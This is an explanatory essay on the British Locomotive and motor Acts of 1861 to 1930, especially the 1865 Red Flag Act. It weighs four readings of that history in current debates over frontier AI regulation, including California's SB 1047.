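# Early Automobile Regulation as Evidence on Premature AI Rules

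## The early motor laws and what they required

Between 1861 and 1930, the British Parliament passed a series of Acts regulating self-propelled vehicles on public roads. The earliest Acts dealt with steam engines, and later ones dealt mainly with motor cars. The best known is the Locomotives Act 1865, often called the Red Flag Act, which required a person carrying a red flag to walk ahead of every such vehicle. Some American states later passed similar laws. Critics of early rules for artificial intelligence (AI) now often cite the British Act as a warning.

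The main early motor laws were six Acts of Parliament. Parliament passed the Locomotive Act 1861, tightened it in 1865 and changed it again in the Highways and Locomotives (Amendment) Act 1878. The Locomotives on Highways Act 1896 freed light vehicles from the earlier rules, the Motor Car Act 1903 added registration numbers and driving licences, and the Road Traffic Act 1930 replaced the Acts of 1896 and 1903. In the early Acts, "locomotive" meant any road vehicle moved by steam or other non-animal power, a definition that later took in motor cars.

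### The traction engine

A traction engine is a heavy, slow steam vehicle for farm work and haulage. Farmers in the 1860s used it for threshing and, increasingly, for ploughing. If the engine had dragged a plough behind it, its weight would have packed down the soil ahead of the blades, so the crew kept it at the edge of the field. Winding gear on the engine pulled a rope that ran round an anchor on the far side, and the rope drew the plough across. The engine then moved forward along the edge for the next strip.

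A portable steam engine could drive similar ploughing gear from a corner of the field, but it needed horses to reach the next job. A traction engine moved under its own power and towed the gear as well. Self-propulsion mattered because contractors owned many of the engines and hired them out from farm to farm, so the work depended on the public road. The law already let contractors use horses to haul a traction engine between farms, even though it could move itself.

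Steam carriages were already carrying passengers in the 1830s. John Agnew (2020), in *Steam engines on UK roads, 1862–1865*, cites an 1836 newspaper report of one in London that carried 2,980 passengers in about a month. By 1860 such services had long since ended. Their builders had hidden the machinery, burned coke to avoid smoke and muffled the exhaust. Traction engines, by contrast, burned coal under a tall chimney and let off their steam in loud blasts, and some were eight feet wide, as wide as a narrow lane. They shared the road with many horses, which might rear or bolt. The engines could also haul heavy loads over long distances. In 1857 one pulled a train of loaded wagons 85 miles in three days.

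The existing road law suited road locomotives badly. Trusts ran many main roads as turnpikes and charged tolls under Acts that mostly predated the engines. In the preamble to the first locomotive Act, passed in 1861, Parliament noted that some local tolls "are or may be prohibitory of the Use of Locomotives". The Act was therefore partly meant to let engines use the roads. For every two tons of engine, it capped the toll at the charge for one horse drawing a waggon with similar wheels, so a ten-ton engine paid no more than the toll for five horses.

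### The Acts from 1861 to 1930

| Act | Vehicles covered | Speed limit | Crew | Warning rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotive Act 1861 | Locomotives moved by any non-animal power | 10 mph; 5 mph in towns and villages | Two, plus one with more than two waggons | Two front lights at night |
| Locomotives Act 1865 | As in 1861 | 4 mph; 2 mph in towns and villages | Three, plus one with more than two waggons | One of the crew at least 60 yards ahead on foot with a red flag; no whistle; two front lights at night |
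| Highways and Locomotives (Amendment) Act 1878 (England) | As in 1861 | Unchanged | Unchanged | One of the crew at least 20 yards ahead on foot; no national flag rule |
| Locomotives on Highways Act 1896 | Light locomotives: under three tons unladen | 14 mph, or less by regulation | Earlier crew rules lifted | Bell or other audible instrument; lamp at night |
| Motor Car Act 1903 | Motor cars, the new name for the 1896 class | 20 mph, with lower local limits possible | A licensed driver | As in 1896 |
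| Road Traffic Act 1930 | All motor vehicles, in seven classes | None for cars carrying up to seven passengers on pneumatic tyres; 30 mph for larger passenger vehicles on such tyres; 5 mph for heavy locomotives, 3 mph in towns | A licensed driver; two people for heavy and light locomotives | Equipment rules left to regulations |

Breaking the 1861 speed limit carried a fine of up to £5 for a driver and up to £10 for an owner. Convictions were probably rare. *To the Limit*, a short history of British speed limits on the website roads.org.uk, notes that the engines had no instrument to measure their speed. Owners also had to display their name and the engine's weight on the vehicle. The law also let the government ban engines from a district's roads during the day, and complaints about those bans led Parliament to reconsider the law within four years.

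Three members of Parliament (Holland, Sir Edward Dering and Sir John Hay) sponsored the new bill, which Hansard's entry for 9 March 1865 describes as "for agricultural and other purposes". It became law that July. Parliament replaced the crew and speed sections of the 1861 Act with stricter ones but left much of the older Act in force.

The flag was one of several precautions for the sake of horses. Mental Floss' *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore*, a popular article that reprints much of the statute, lists all the walker's duties: warning riders, signalling the driver to stop when necessary, and helping horses past. Anyone in charge of a horse could halt the engine by raising a hand. The crew could not sound the whistle at all, and could not open the cylinder taps within sight of a horse. These rules applied to locomotives of any size "propelled by Steam or any other than Animal Power",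 and because of that wording they also covered petrol cars thirty years later.

In 1878 Parliament rewrote the paragraph requiring a person to walk ahead of a locomotive for England and dealt with Scotland in a separate Act. It also let local authorities close their roads to locomotives for up to eight consecutive hours a day and let counties charge an annual licence fee of up to £10.

The 1896 Act exempted a vehicle from the earlier Acts if it weighed under three tons unladen, drew no more than one other vehicle and gave off no smoke or visible vapour in normal running. The law then treated it as a carriage. Histories disagree on whether the new speed limit was 14 or 12 mph. Parliament set a maximum of 14 but let the Local Government Board, a central government department, set a lower limit, and the Board chose 12. Solicitors Journal's *Hold your horses* attributes that power to "local authority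 boards", which confuses the national Board with the councils. Heavy engines stayed under the old rules, and Parliament passed another Act for them in 1898.

By 1903 the law regulated drivers as much as their cars. Councils issued licences to car drivers aged 17 or over for five shillings, without a test. Parliament also created an offence of reckless or negligent driving, which courts were to judge by "all the circumstances of the case", including the state of the road and the traffic on it.

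The 1930 Act removed the speed limit for ordinary cars but kept one of 5 mph for the heaviest locomotives, only 1 mph above the 1865 limit. The term "light locomotive" can mislead anyone comparing the Acts, because in 1896 it meant a vehicle under three tons, in practice a car, and in 1930 it meant a hauling vehicle of between 7¼ and 11½ tons.

### Common errors about the Red Flag Act

Parliament wrote the 1865 Act's flag rule for traction engines, about two decades before Karl Benz patented his petrol car in 1886. The Act did hamper early motorists, but it was not aimed at the motor car, as popular accounts often suggest. Parliament had already set speed limits for traction engines in 1861, although The Independent (2015) calls the 1865 limits the world's first.

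England's national flag requirement lasted thirteen years, until Parliament replaced the paragraph containing it in 1878. The new paragraph still required a person on foot in front of the engine, now at least twenty yards ahead, but did not mention a flag. The other frequent mistake is to say that the flag was required until 1896, as Mental Floss and Solicitors Journal both do.

The confusion is understandable, because flags did not vanish from the roads in 1878. Some local authorities still required them through byelaws, at times exceeding the powers that the Act gave them. Worcester People and Places' *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023) describes how Henry Hewetson, the English agent for Benz, mocked such demands. Because the law set no size for the flag, his young son carried a pencil with an inch of red ribbon on it, which infuriated the police. Motorists celebrating the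 1896 Act then tore a red flag in half before driving from London to Brighton, which must have helped the legend. The national rules that light vehicles escaped in 1896 were those that required a walker and a crew of three and limited speed to 4 mph.

### Terms for describing early rules

A *premature rule* is one that lawmakers fix before anyone knows the technology's main form, uses and dangers, so the same rule can be premature for one machine and timely for another. The 1865 requirement for a crew of three was premature for petrol cars, which nobody had yet built, but much less clearly so for traction engines, which had been on the roads for years.

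*Ossification* is the persistence of a rule after the facts behind it have changed, because changing it is slow or difficult. In 1895, light petrol cars were still subject to the 4 mph limit that Parliament had set for traction engines. But lawmakers may also keep an old rule because they still think it right, as they perhaps did in 1930 with the low speed limits for heavy locomotives, so age alone does not prove ossification.

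A *technology-specific rule* names a machine, component or technical measure, as the red flag rule did, while a *performance standard* states a result and leaves the design to the maker. The closest motor example of a performance standard is in the 1896 Act, which required a light locomotive to carry a bell "or other instrument capable of giving audible and sufficient warning", so a maker could fit a horn instead without a new law.

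Two legal devices can make revision easier. A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The 1903 Act was due to lapse at the end of 1906, but Parliament extended it until 1930 through successive Expiring Laws Continuance Acts, each of which renewed a list of temporary laws together. A *delegated power* lets a minister or agency set or change details without a new statute. The Local Government Board used such a power to lower the 14 mph limit to 12 mph.

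Under the 1930 Act, the Minister of Transport could vary the speed limits by regulation, but only with the approval of both Houses of Parliament. The Minister could not impose a limit on a class of vehicle that the Act had left without one, but could change the weight thresholds between classes and permit trials of new types of vehicle. These provisions are early examples of *adaptive regulation*, meaning rules designed to change with evidence, through reviews, delegated powers or adjustable thresholds.

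A problem of timing underlies all these terms. The British technology scholar David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and writers now call it the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, a society can still easily change how it develops but knows too little about its harms to choose the right controls. By the time the harms are clear, firms, users and other technologies depend on it, and controlling it has become expensive and slow.

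The motor laws illustrate both halves of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's harms are hard to foresee early and the technology is hard to control later. No member of Parliament in 1865 could have weighed the dangers of a petrol car. By 1903 motorists had an influential Automobile Club, whose chairman opposed any speed limit and called the member of Parliament John Douglas-Scott-Montagu a "traitor" for accepting one. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that stay easy to correct, but this advice does not settle how much early control is worth having.

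Frontier AI law regulates the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of these laws define such models by a *compute threshold*, a legal cutoff set at a given number of calculations used in training.

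## Four readings of the record in the AI debate

People who argue about frontier AI law draw four different lessons from the early motor laws. Some say that early rules stifle a technology and let other countries take the lead. Others blame how Parliament scoped and updated the rules, not how early it passed them. Supporters of stronger safety law think governments made a worse mistake later by waiting decades to make cars safer. Sceptics doubt that one case, remembered because it looks absurd, proves much about AI. Some writers hold more than one of these positions.

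### Early rules stifle a technology

Keith Lindsey's *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a student note in the Washington University Law Review, is the most detailed recent use of the analogy. Lindsey compares the Red Flag Act with SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models, measured by training cost and compute, to assess the models' risks and keep the ability to shut them down.

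Lindsey grants that Parliament saw real dangers in 1865, but its members lacked knowledge of the technology and where it was heading. They could not agree how far ahead of the engine the walker should go. Some proposed at least 100 yards, others proposed at most 60, and one suggestion was to let the crew decide. Lindsey wonders whether a prudent legislature would have concluded that it was "in over its head". Engineers then developed much lighter vehicles, and the law treated a one-ton car like a fourteen-ton traction engine. Critics of SB 1047 similarly feared that rigid definitions and heavy fines would slow AI development or push it abroad. Lindsey concludes that regulators who act too forcefully and too early may do more damage than the technology would have.

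Lindsey's case is weakest on the damage to industry. Lindsey reports that commentators blame the Act for Britain's loss of its early lead to France, Germany and the United States, but footnote 137 declines to prove them right, calling this "beyond the scope of this Note". The argument requires only that people held this belief, from before the Act until at least 2015. The source for 2015 is *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects*, a feature in The Independent (Marsden, 2015). Yet the main text says that the Act's costs "far outweighed" its benefits, which a long-lived belief in those costs cannot establish. Lindsey also dates the end of the flag rule to 1896, but it ended in England in 1878.

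Other writers state the industrial damage as fact. Human Progress' *Don't Slam the Brakes on Technological Progress* (2025), an article about driverless cars that first ran in The Times, warns against "hiding behind a modern red flag". It says the 1865 Act "certainly stunted any early car industry" and served the horse-drawn carriage and rail lobbies. Emilio Kyprianou, a law student blogging for the Open University, claims that stagecoach and train companies lobbied for the Act because they feared the car, although the petrol car was still two decades away. Asia Business Daily cited Britain's loss of its lead when it warned that South Korea's approach to data regulation would shape the country's future in AI.

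In *The red flag (not that one)*, a critical post on the blog Crooked Timber, the economist John Quiggin writes that the investor and Meta board member Marc Andreessen has made the comparison in interviews (John Q, 2026).

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, has used the flag to make a subtler argument about what lawmakers can know. AEI's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024) presents the flag as a case of the precautionary principle, the idea that a society should proceed carefully with an innovation until it knows more about the effects. The trouble is that lawmakers can take precautions only against dangers they already recognise. AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025) then lists three ways in which the flag laws failed:

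- They denied the public the benefit of faster travel.
- They addressed the danger of a vehicle escaping its driver's control, which was greater with a horse than with an engine.
- They kept people from learning how to behave around fast vehicles, so more people came to harm once the rules ended.

AEI expects the same failures if governments regulate generative AI as though it were older, more predictable software.

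The first of these points is sound, but the other two are doubtful. The passage AEI quotes from the Act shows that Parliament worried mainly about engines frightening horses. AEI gives no figures for people hurt after repeal. John Q estimates that England then had a few dozen cars at most, so few people can have met one in the first months.

Ministers and policy analysts also make the case against early rules without mentioning the flag. In December 2026 the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory outside testing of AI systems before release. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports that he feared further rules could make it harder for Britain to use leading systems built abroad. In the United States, Adam Thierer objected to more than 500 state AI bills and singled out SB 1047 as especially bad, according to R Street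 Institute's *Applying the Precautionary Principle to AI Will Kill Tech Progress*.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), a law article, makes the strongest general version of the argument without relying on the British car industry. It describes a recurring cycle, from the printing press through film and video games to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at a technology, come to fear it and then legislate. The article argues that laws made out of this fear tend to go wrong because legislators cannot gather the scattered, changing knowledge that good rules would need, and because established firms are best placed to influence the drafting. One of its examples is Mississippi's age-verification law for social media, which led the small network Bluesky to stop operating in the state.

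Dickinson would rely instead on general law, such as fraud, contract and negligence law, which courts can extend to new machines case by case. That approach works best where a court can identify the harm and compensate the victim afterwards. It offers less protection against harms too large for any developer to pay for, the kind SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

### The rules were badly scoped and hard to update

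Much of Lindsey's evidence fits the diagnosis that the Act defined a locomotive too broadly. Lindsey sees the core flaw as the drafters' failure to foresee how quickly vehicles would change, but that failure did its harm through the broad definition. If Parliament had set a weight limit in 1865, as it did in 1896, light cars would have been exempt from the flag and three-person crew requirements from the start, and the rules for traction engines could have stayed as they were.

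Lindsey's remedies also assume that governments will regulate AI. They include technical expertise, regular review, and oversight independent of industry. One model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose inspectors have offices at nuclear plants but report to administrators elsewhere.

In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) explain how a legislature could make an AI law easier to correct. They would rather leave most problems to the courts, but they recommend three devices if legislators insist on a statute. A sunset clause requires a law's supporters to show that it works before the legislature renews it. A sunrise clause delays the law until the government is ready to enforce it, for example until an agency has staff who can judge the documents that AI developers must file. The third device is a compulsory review, with the reviewer, the measures of success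 and the findings that would lead to repeal all named in the statute.

Dickinson and Frazier doubt that politicians will adopt any of this. Voters reward visible action, and revising a law can look like backtracking.

Complaints about current AI laws often concern design too. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, praises South Korea's AI law for its national strategy. But ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) criticises definitions so broad that they cover ordinary tools, blunt compute thresholds, and reporting duties that focus more on process than performance. The consultancy Best Practice AI welcomes AI equivalents of seat belts and speed limits, but not of the red flag requirement.

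Defenders of early restraint can answer that lawmakers get the scope of rules wrong *because* they act early. No one in 1865 could have described a petrol car. Broad, neutral wording does not solve the problem either, since the phrase "any other than Animal Power" brought petrol cars under the Act. Dickinson and Frazier make the same point about the US Copyright Act of 1976, which protects works in any medium "now known or later developed" but which courts have struggled to apply to AI.

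Fixed numbers can also fail by covering too much or too little. Dickinson and Frazier expect compute thresholds to cover far more models than legislators intended, while Lindsey expected SB 1047's cost threshold to cover fewer and fewer as training became cheaper. The case for better design is therefore strongest when the design requires little foresight from lawmakers and focuses on making errors easy to fix.

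### Waiting for safety law cost more

John Q turns the analogy against Andreessen. He argues that the flag rule did little to hold back motoring, since it ended before Benz built a car, and that what followed was worse. Wealthy owners and manufacturers formed a small but powerful lobby, upper-class drivers largely ignored the new speed limits, and Parliament then abolished the limit for ordinary cars. In 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people in Britain. About 70 per cent were pedestrians and cyclists, when barely one household in ten owned a car, so most of the risk fell on people who had not chosen it.

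Parliament reversed course in 1935 and set a 30 mph limit in built-up areas. The police enforced it with unmarked cars, and speeding fines passed 75,000 in the first full calendar year. Road deaths fell by more than 10 per cent in the limit's first year. John Q adds that the Australian state of Victoria made seat belts compulsory in 1970, and deaths fell by 13 per cent in a single year.

These figures support the view that safety rules can save lives quickly, although a one-year fall is not enough to separate the effect of the 30 mph limit from that of stricter policing. They are less clear evidence about timing, because Britain had a speed limit for cars from 1896, and the problem in the 1920s was mainly poor enforcement, followed by repeal. The wider argument is that rules that are too strict are easier to correct than rules that come too late, since Parliament could repeal a strict rule,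 as it did in 1896, but could not reverse deaths.

Some supporters of AI regulation already think governments are late. Lord Holmes asked in the House of Lords in February 2025 whether AI legislation was overdue (*Artificial Intelligence*). He gave the example of a jobseeker who keeps missing the shortlist without knowing that AI is involved, and argued that "right-sized regulation" would be good for innovation. Rao (2026) reports in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* that one of the so-called godfathers of AI wants governments to approach AI as they do medicine or aviation.

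Lindsey's note also gives a good example of the harm weak early law can do. Under the US Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, a manufacturer could claim that a medicine cured cancer as long as the label listed the ingredients accurately. The government had to prove that a product was harmful after it had gone on sale, and cosmetics had no federal oversight for decades. Lindsey concludes from this that AI developers should have to demonstrate safety before harm occurs. That would be a stricter rule than SB 1047, which required a risk assessment but no government finding that a model was safe. The proposal is in tension with the note's warning, a few pages later, against regulating too hard and too early.

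Opponents of regulation also argue that their position would save lives. Andreessen wrote in his 2023 manifesto that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and Human Progress argues that driverless cars would make roads safer.

A death toll also cannot show whether a technology was worth having. Wittasek (2026) notes in *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning* that cars have killed about four million Americans since 1899, and retells a puzzle that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi put to law students. An evil god offers to improve everyday life in return for killing a thousand randomly chosen young people every year. Nearly all the students refused, and Calabresi then asked how the bargain differed from the car. A government that looked only at deaths would have banned cars. The case against delay has to show that particular safety measures were available earlier and would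 have saved lives while keeping most of the car's benefits.

### One absurd case proves little

Critics of AI regulation chose the Red Flag Act as an example because a man walking in front of a car is a ridiculous picture, and early rules that worked make duller stories. Parliament introduced registration numbers and driving licences in 1903, for example, when cars were still new, and Britain still has both. To learn how early rules usually turn out, a researcher would need a sample chosen without regard to the result.

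Other examples point to other conclusions, and a writer's choice of case often determines the lesson. Gruver (2026), in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*, compares today's AI industry to American finance in the 1930s, which was also largely unregulated, and looks to President Franklin Roosevelt for guidance. AEI's second example is European broadband, where it says rules suited to telephone monopolies deterred investment in rival networks. Lindsey's note presents the American steamboat Acts of 1838, 1852 and 1871 and the food and drug laws of 1906 as efforts that failed to prevent harm, but the Red Flag Act as one that caused it.

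This objection limits what the motor laws can prove, but a single case can still show that something is possible. The 1865 Act shows that a general definition can cover machines its drafters never imagined, and that the resulting rule can survive for years. It does not show how often this happens, or whether lawmakers would do better to wait. The same limit applies to the 1930s and to every other single precedent, including those that favour regulation.

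### The questions in dispute

Seven questions divide these readings. Six are about the historical record, and the last is about the comparison itself.

- **Who wanted the rules?** If carriage and railway companies were behind the 1865 Act, it is a warning about established firms using safety as a pretext. Lindsey's authority for that claim is Marsden's newspaper feature. If the pressure came from people who used the roads, the Act looks more like a response to a real danger.
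- **Why did the rules last?** Parliament may have found them hard to change, or it may have seen little reason to change them while almost nobody owned a car. Only the first explanation supports the charge of ossification.
- **Did expiry dates help?** Dickinson and Frazier hope that a sunset clause will force lawmakers to test a rule before renewing it. Parliament kept the 1903 Act alive for more than two decades after its original expiry date.
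- **What did the rules cost British industry?** The claim that early regulation gave other countries the lead depends on the answer, and Lindsey leaves it open.
- **What did delay cost in lives?** The answer depends on which safety measures were practical at the time, and on how many deaths they would have prevented.
- **Do agencies adapt better than legislatures?** Lindsey wants expert oversight that can keep up with the technology. Dickinson replies that procedure can make agencies unable or unwilling to update their own rules.
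- **How far do cars resemble AI?** Even a settled account of the motor laws would be a poor guide if AI develops, spreads or causes harm in a very different way.

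## Who wanted the red flag rule, and why

Farmers, contractors and engine makers asked Parliament for the law that became the 1865 Act. Under the 1861 Act, the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for policing, could ban their engines from the roads during the day, and they wanted fixed national rules instead. In return, they accepted the requirement that a person walk ahead of each engine, among other restrictions. Popular accounts attribute the law to railway companies and horse-carriage operators, an explanation that probably comes from an older dispute over steam carriages.

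### Steam carriages and tolls in the 1830s

In 1831 Sir Charles Dance ran a steam carriage service between Gloucester and Cheltenham, using vehicles by the inventor Goldsworthy Gurney. They carried 3,000 people in four months, according to a petition from Gurney that Hansard reported in 1834. Turnpike trusts obtained local Acts that set far higher tolls for steam carriages than for horse-drawn coaches. Hansard records that Gurney asked Parliament in July 1831 to put the two on the same terms.

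A Commons select committee looked into the matter that year. The Northampton Mercury reprinted its report in December 1831 under the title *Rail Roads and Steam-Carriages*, with Gurney's examples of the tolls:

| Road | Gurney's steam carriage | Horse-drawn coach |
|---|---|---|
| Liverpool and Prescot | £2 8s. | 4s. |
| Bathgate | £1 7s. 1d. | 5s. |
| Ashburnham and Totnes | £2 | 3s. |
| Teignmouth and Dawlish | 12s. | 2s. |

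The committee found little to justify charges five to thirteen times as high. Witnesses who had travelled in steam carriages said the vehicles seldom frightened horses, and the engineer John Macneill estimated that the feet of a fast coach's horses did nearly three times as much damage to a road as its wheels. The committee wanted most passenger steam carriages to pay the same as a four-horse coach, and small ones the same as a two-horse carriage.

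It also admitted, in the next instalment of *Rail Roads and Steam-Carriages*, that its confidence in steam sparing the roads rested more on theory than on practical experience, and that some witnesses had an interest in the result. It therefore advised the House against any permanent rules in favour of steam. It recommended that Parliament suspend the hostile tolls for three years and use the time to learn how the carriages affected the roads.

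This was a sensible plan for an uncertain technology, but it did not become law. The Commons passed a relief bill and the Lords rejected it, according to Hansard's report of the 1834 petition. When another tolls bill reached the Lords in 1836, the Marquess of Salisbury threatened to oppose it unless a committee first heard from people whose interests it might affect, according to Hansard.

In an 1836 book quoted by Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry, the steam-carriage builder Francis Maceroni accused wealthy horse-coach proprietors, country gentlemen and magistrates of conspiring to get the tolls through Parliament. Steam carriages did meet hostility on the road. Agnew cites an 1833 case in which a court convicted a London omnibus driver of deliberately damaging one.

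The trusts may have had ordinary motives too. Agnew suggests that one in Gloucestershire feared damage to its road, or the loss of the horse tolls that paid for repairs. During a dispute over Scottish tolls in August 1831, Sir George Clerk denied that they were prohibitive and said that the inventor had proposed the scale, according to Hansard. It is also uncertain whether the tolls caused steam carriages to fail. *Technological Failures in the History of Capitalism*, a business history paper, notes that most historians blame the tolls but questions whether steam carriages would ever have been cheaper to run than stage coaches.

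### The Home Secretary's power to restrict engines

Tolls were another reason Parliament discussed traction engines. According to Hansard, the Earl of Caithness told the Lords in July 1861 that a Manchester businessman had used one to haul coal about seven miles for 2s. a ton, compared with 3s. 6d. by horse. But tolls added 4s. a ton for the engine and only 3½d. for horses, so the engine cost more overall.

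A bill to deal with the Manchester case had already failed in 1859. According to Hansard, the Home Secretary, Sir George Lewis, thought the trials had been too small to justify legislation. When members tried again in 1860, one supporter called the bill "merely intended as a tentative measure". The experiment was acceptable because the bill gave a minister discretion to stop a dangerous engine quickly, without waiting for a prosecution for nuisance. Hansard records that one member found this power anomalous. He argued that Parliament did not deal with larceny by letting the Home Secretary prohibit it, and that here too it should define the offence and leave the courts to punish it.

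Members also disagreed about whether towns should hold the power. Colonel Wilson Patten described how a man travelling with a dogcart from the south of England to the north could pass freely through one town and face prison in the next. He feared the same confusion for engines. According to Hansard, the Commons voted 103 to 32 in June 1861 against requiring a licence from every borough on the route.

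In the House of Lords, the Earl of Eglinton called the 1861 bill "rather premature" because he saw no general demand for it. Lord Redesdale's objection was more useful. He said the bill contained no provision about what a "locomotive" was to be, and Hansard records no answer.

His warning matters because Parliament already knew of machines very different from traction engines. The 1831 committee had concluded that a steam carriage could carry more than fourteen passengers at ten miles an hour and weigh under three tons, including fuel, water and attendants. Parliament eventually adopted a three-ton threshold, measured unladen, in 1896. Caithness had a steam carriage of his own. A member who remembered the 1830s could have proposed separate treatment for light passenger vehicles without foreseeing the petrol car.

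Once the Act was in force, an order restricting engines in a district began with a complaint from local inhabitants. If magistrates backed the complaint, the Home Secretary asked the county's chief constable to check the facts and then decided whether to issue the order. Sir George Grey, Home Secretary by 1865, told the Commons that he had never banned engines outright. Hansard reports that his orders usually let them run only between ten or eleven at night and six or seven in the morning.

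Agnew describes how, from 1862, a ploughing engine in a restricted district could not travel by road in daylight, even from one field to the next. For a farm contractor, that was close to a ban. Lord Kinnaird, who owned two engines, told the Lords how hard it was to get one into a field in the dark. He said the police in Kent had threatened a fine even for crossing a turnpike road with an engine by day.

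The power also gave the Home Secretary less discretion than it appeared to. Grey told a deputation in February 1865 that he "felt bound to act" if the chief constable confirmed the facts. Agnew finds that a minority of local people obtained the order at Eastry in Kent, reportedly with the chief constable's support, and that much the same happened in a case reported by the Leeds Mercury. The procedure gave weight to anyone's complaint about an engine but did not require the Home Secretary to consider what farmers would lose.

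### A bill for the engine owners

The February deputation, which included Thomas Aveling, a leading maker of traction engines, had come to protest against the orders. Within a month Edward Holland and his two allies introduced their bill. Grey told the Commons that the bill's whole purpose lay in one clause, which repealed his own power. He was not anxious to keep that power, but he wanted some other control in its place.

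According to Hansard, the Earl of Hardwicke, who moved the bill in the Lords, said local authorities had appealed to the Home Secretary so often that "a valuable mode of traction was now almost entirely put a stop to". He may have exaggerated, since the Home Secretary's orders covered only some districts and Scotland had none. Grey denied that the 1861 system had broken down, but he thought farmers and engine owners had a reasonable complaint, because their engines had to travel constantly between farms.

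Besides ending the Home Secretary's orders, the bill helped engine owners by raising the normal limits on width and weight from seven feet and twelve tons to nine feet and fourteen tons. It also let farmers use ploughing engines within 25 yards of a road, where the law had prohibited steam engines unless a screen hid them. One member said that without this change, farmers with the new double-engine ploughs would have to leave a strip of every roadside field unploughed.

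In return they accepted a third crew member, the walker, the ban on whistling and the lower speed limits. The limits probably restricted them little, since the engine on the long haul of 1857 had covered under 30 miles a day.

The bill's opponents thought it too generous. According to Hansard, John Greenwood tried to defeat it at its third reading in the Commons, arguing that engines would ruin narrow country roads. In the Lords, the Earl of Carnarvon objected to removing the Home Secretary's power, which he considered one of the most valuable safeguards in the old law, and he had the bill sent to a select committee.

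Kinnaird then accused the bill's enemies of packing that committee. He said most of the peers on the first list had spoken against the bill or privately disliked it. He added that one peer had told his tenants they would lose their farms if they used an engine near a road. Hansard reports that Carnarvon denied the charge but called the bill "a dangerous measure". The House added all four peers Kinnaird had asked for. The committee also included the Marquess of Salisbury, who had held up the steam carriage bill in 1836.

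Two members of the Commons criticised the bill on other grounds. Acton Ayrton pointed out that a slow engine obstructs traffic for longer, and he almost believed that ten miles an hour would be better than two in London. Edward Warner thought that the owners' liability for accidents was the public's real protection, and that manufacturers could fix the noise. Grey took up part of Warner's point by adding a proviso that nothing in the Act would stop an injured person from suing for damages, so the new rules supplemented the ordinary law of negligence and nuisance.

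### The argument over sixty yards

Hansard's report of 26 April 1865 shows a practical disagreement about how far ahead of the engine the walker should be, though Keith Lindsey takes the debate as a sign that Parliament was out of its depth. A walker far ahead could warn a fast carriage in time, but the engine's driver might lose sight of the signals. Sir William Miles thought 100 yards too far because the driver would often not see the walker, especially near towns. John Hardy thought it not an inch too far because a fast horse and carriage in a narrow lane could reach the engine before anyone saw it. Sir Edward Dering, one of the bill's sponsors, doubted that any single distance could suit both a straight country road and a winding lane.

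Holland's text put the walker "not less than" sixty yards in front. Sir John Shelley proposed "not more than", and the Commons agreed by 90 votes to 32, turning the minimum into a maximum. Edward Fellowes then moved to replace sixty with 100. Grey warned him that this would defeat his own purpose, presumably because a higher maximum would not oblige anyone to walk farther ahead. Members kept sixty by 73 votes to 35, but the vote did not require a sixty-yard gap, since a gap of five yards would have been lawful under the wording then before the House.

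Carnarvon spotted the problem in the Lords. But the Act passed in July required "not less than Sixty Yards", so someone had restored the minimum in the meantime. This most likely happened in the Lords select committee, where several of the bill's critics sat.

The flag itself may have been added at the same stage. No speaker mentioned one in the Commons committee or at the Lords second reading, and Carnarvon described a man signalling with his hand. The omission is weak evidence, because speakers did not list every detail of the bill. But if the later committee did add the flag, the best-known part of the Act came from a body in which the engines' opponents had strong influence, not from the farmers' allies who wrote the bill.

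### What members knew about accidents

Grey said that fatal accidents had occurred, without giving a number or a place. He told the Commons that the engines were "formidable affairs in narrow lanes". Philip Wykeham Martin answered with a certificate from the authorities in Rochester and Chatham. Engines had used the narrow streets there for seven years without an accident, and horses soon got used to them. Colonel Sykes thought that horses were more likely to shy at roadside heaps of stones.

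Caithness told the Lords that he had driven an engine 160 miles from Inverness to John o'Groats without frightening a single horse. In his experience, the trouble started when a carter seized the horse's head and shook it. Still, he did not claim that the engines were free from danger, and he thought it a good idea to have someone sixty yards ahead of them.

Much of the favourable evidence came from people with a stake in the engines, and largely from places where horses met engines often. Caithness was an enthusiast who drove them himself, and Aveling built his in Rochester. The opponents were thinking of lanes where a horse might be meeting an engine for the first time. Both sides could have been right, but neither offered a count of accidents per engine or per mile. The Home Office might have compiled one from the chief constables' reports on which it had based its orders, but Grey cited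 no such count.

The evidence therefore supported some precaution for frightened horses, but gave no particular reason to choose a speed limit of 4 mph over 5, or a crew of three over two.

### The railway and horse lobbies

Marsden writes in a newspaper feature that carriage operators and railway companies lobbied hard before Parliament passed the Act, but cites no source. Human Progress and Emilio Kyprianou give much the same account. Others cite A. J. Smith's *Privatized Infrastructure* (1999), a book about the role of government in financing public works, which is a weak source on a parliamentary campaign more than a century earlier.

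Specialist histories explain the laws differently. T. R. Nicholson's *The Birth of the British Motor Car* (1982) is the usual authority for this period, and writers who draw on it describe the 1861 Act as a settlement between several interests. Agnew, who worked from newspapers and parliamentary archives, attributes the 1865 change in the law to campaigning against the daytime bans. People had sought those bans because they considered engines a danger or nuisance in their own districts.

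In the main 1865 debates, no speaker argued for a railway or a coaching business. This is only modest evidence that those businesses weren't behind the bill, because a company that lobbied in private would have left no trace in Hansard. The bill's content is stronger evidence, because it did away with the Home Secretary's orders, which were already useful to any railway or carriage company that wanted engines off the roads. Traction engines moving at walking pace also competed poorly with trains, and some brought the railways business by carrying coal from the station into town.

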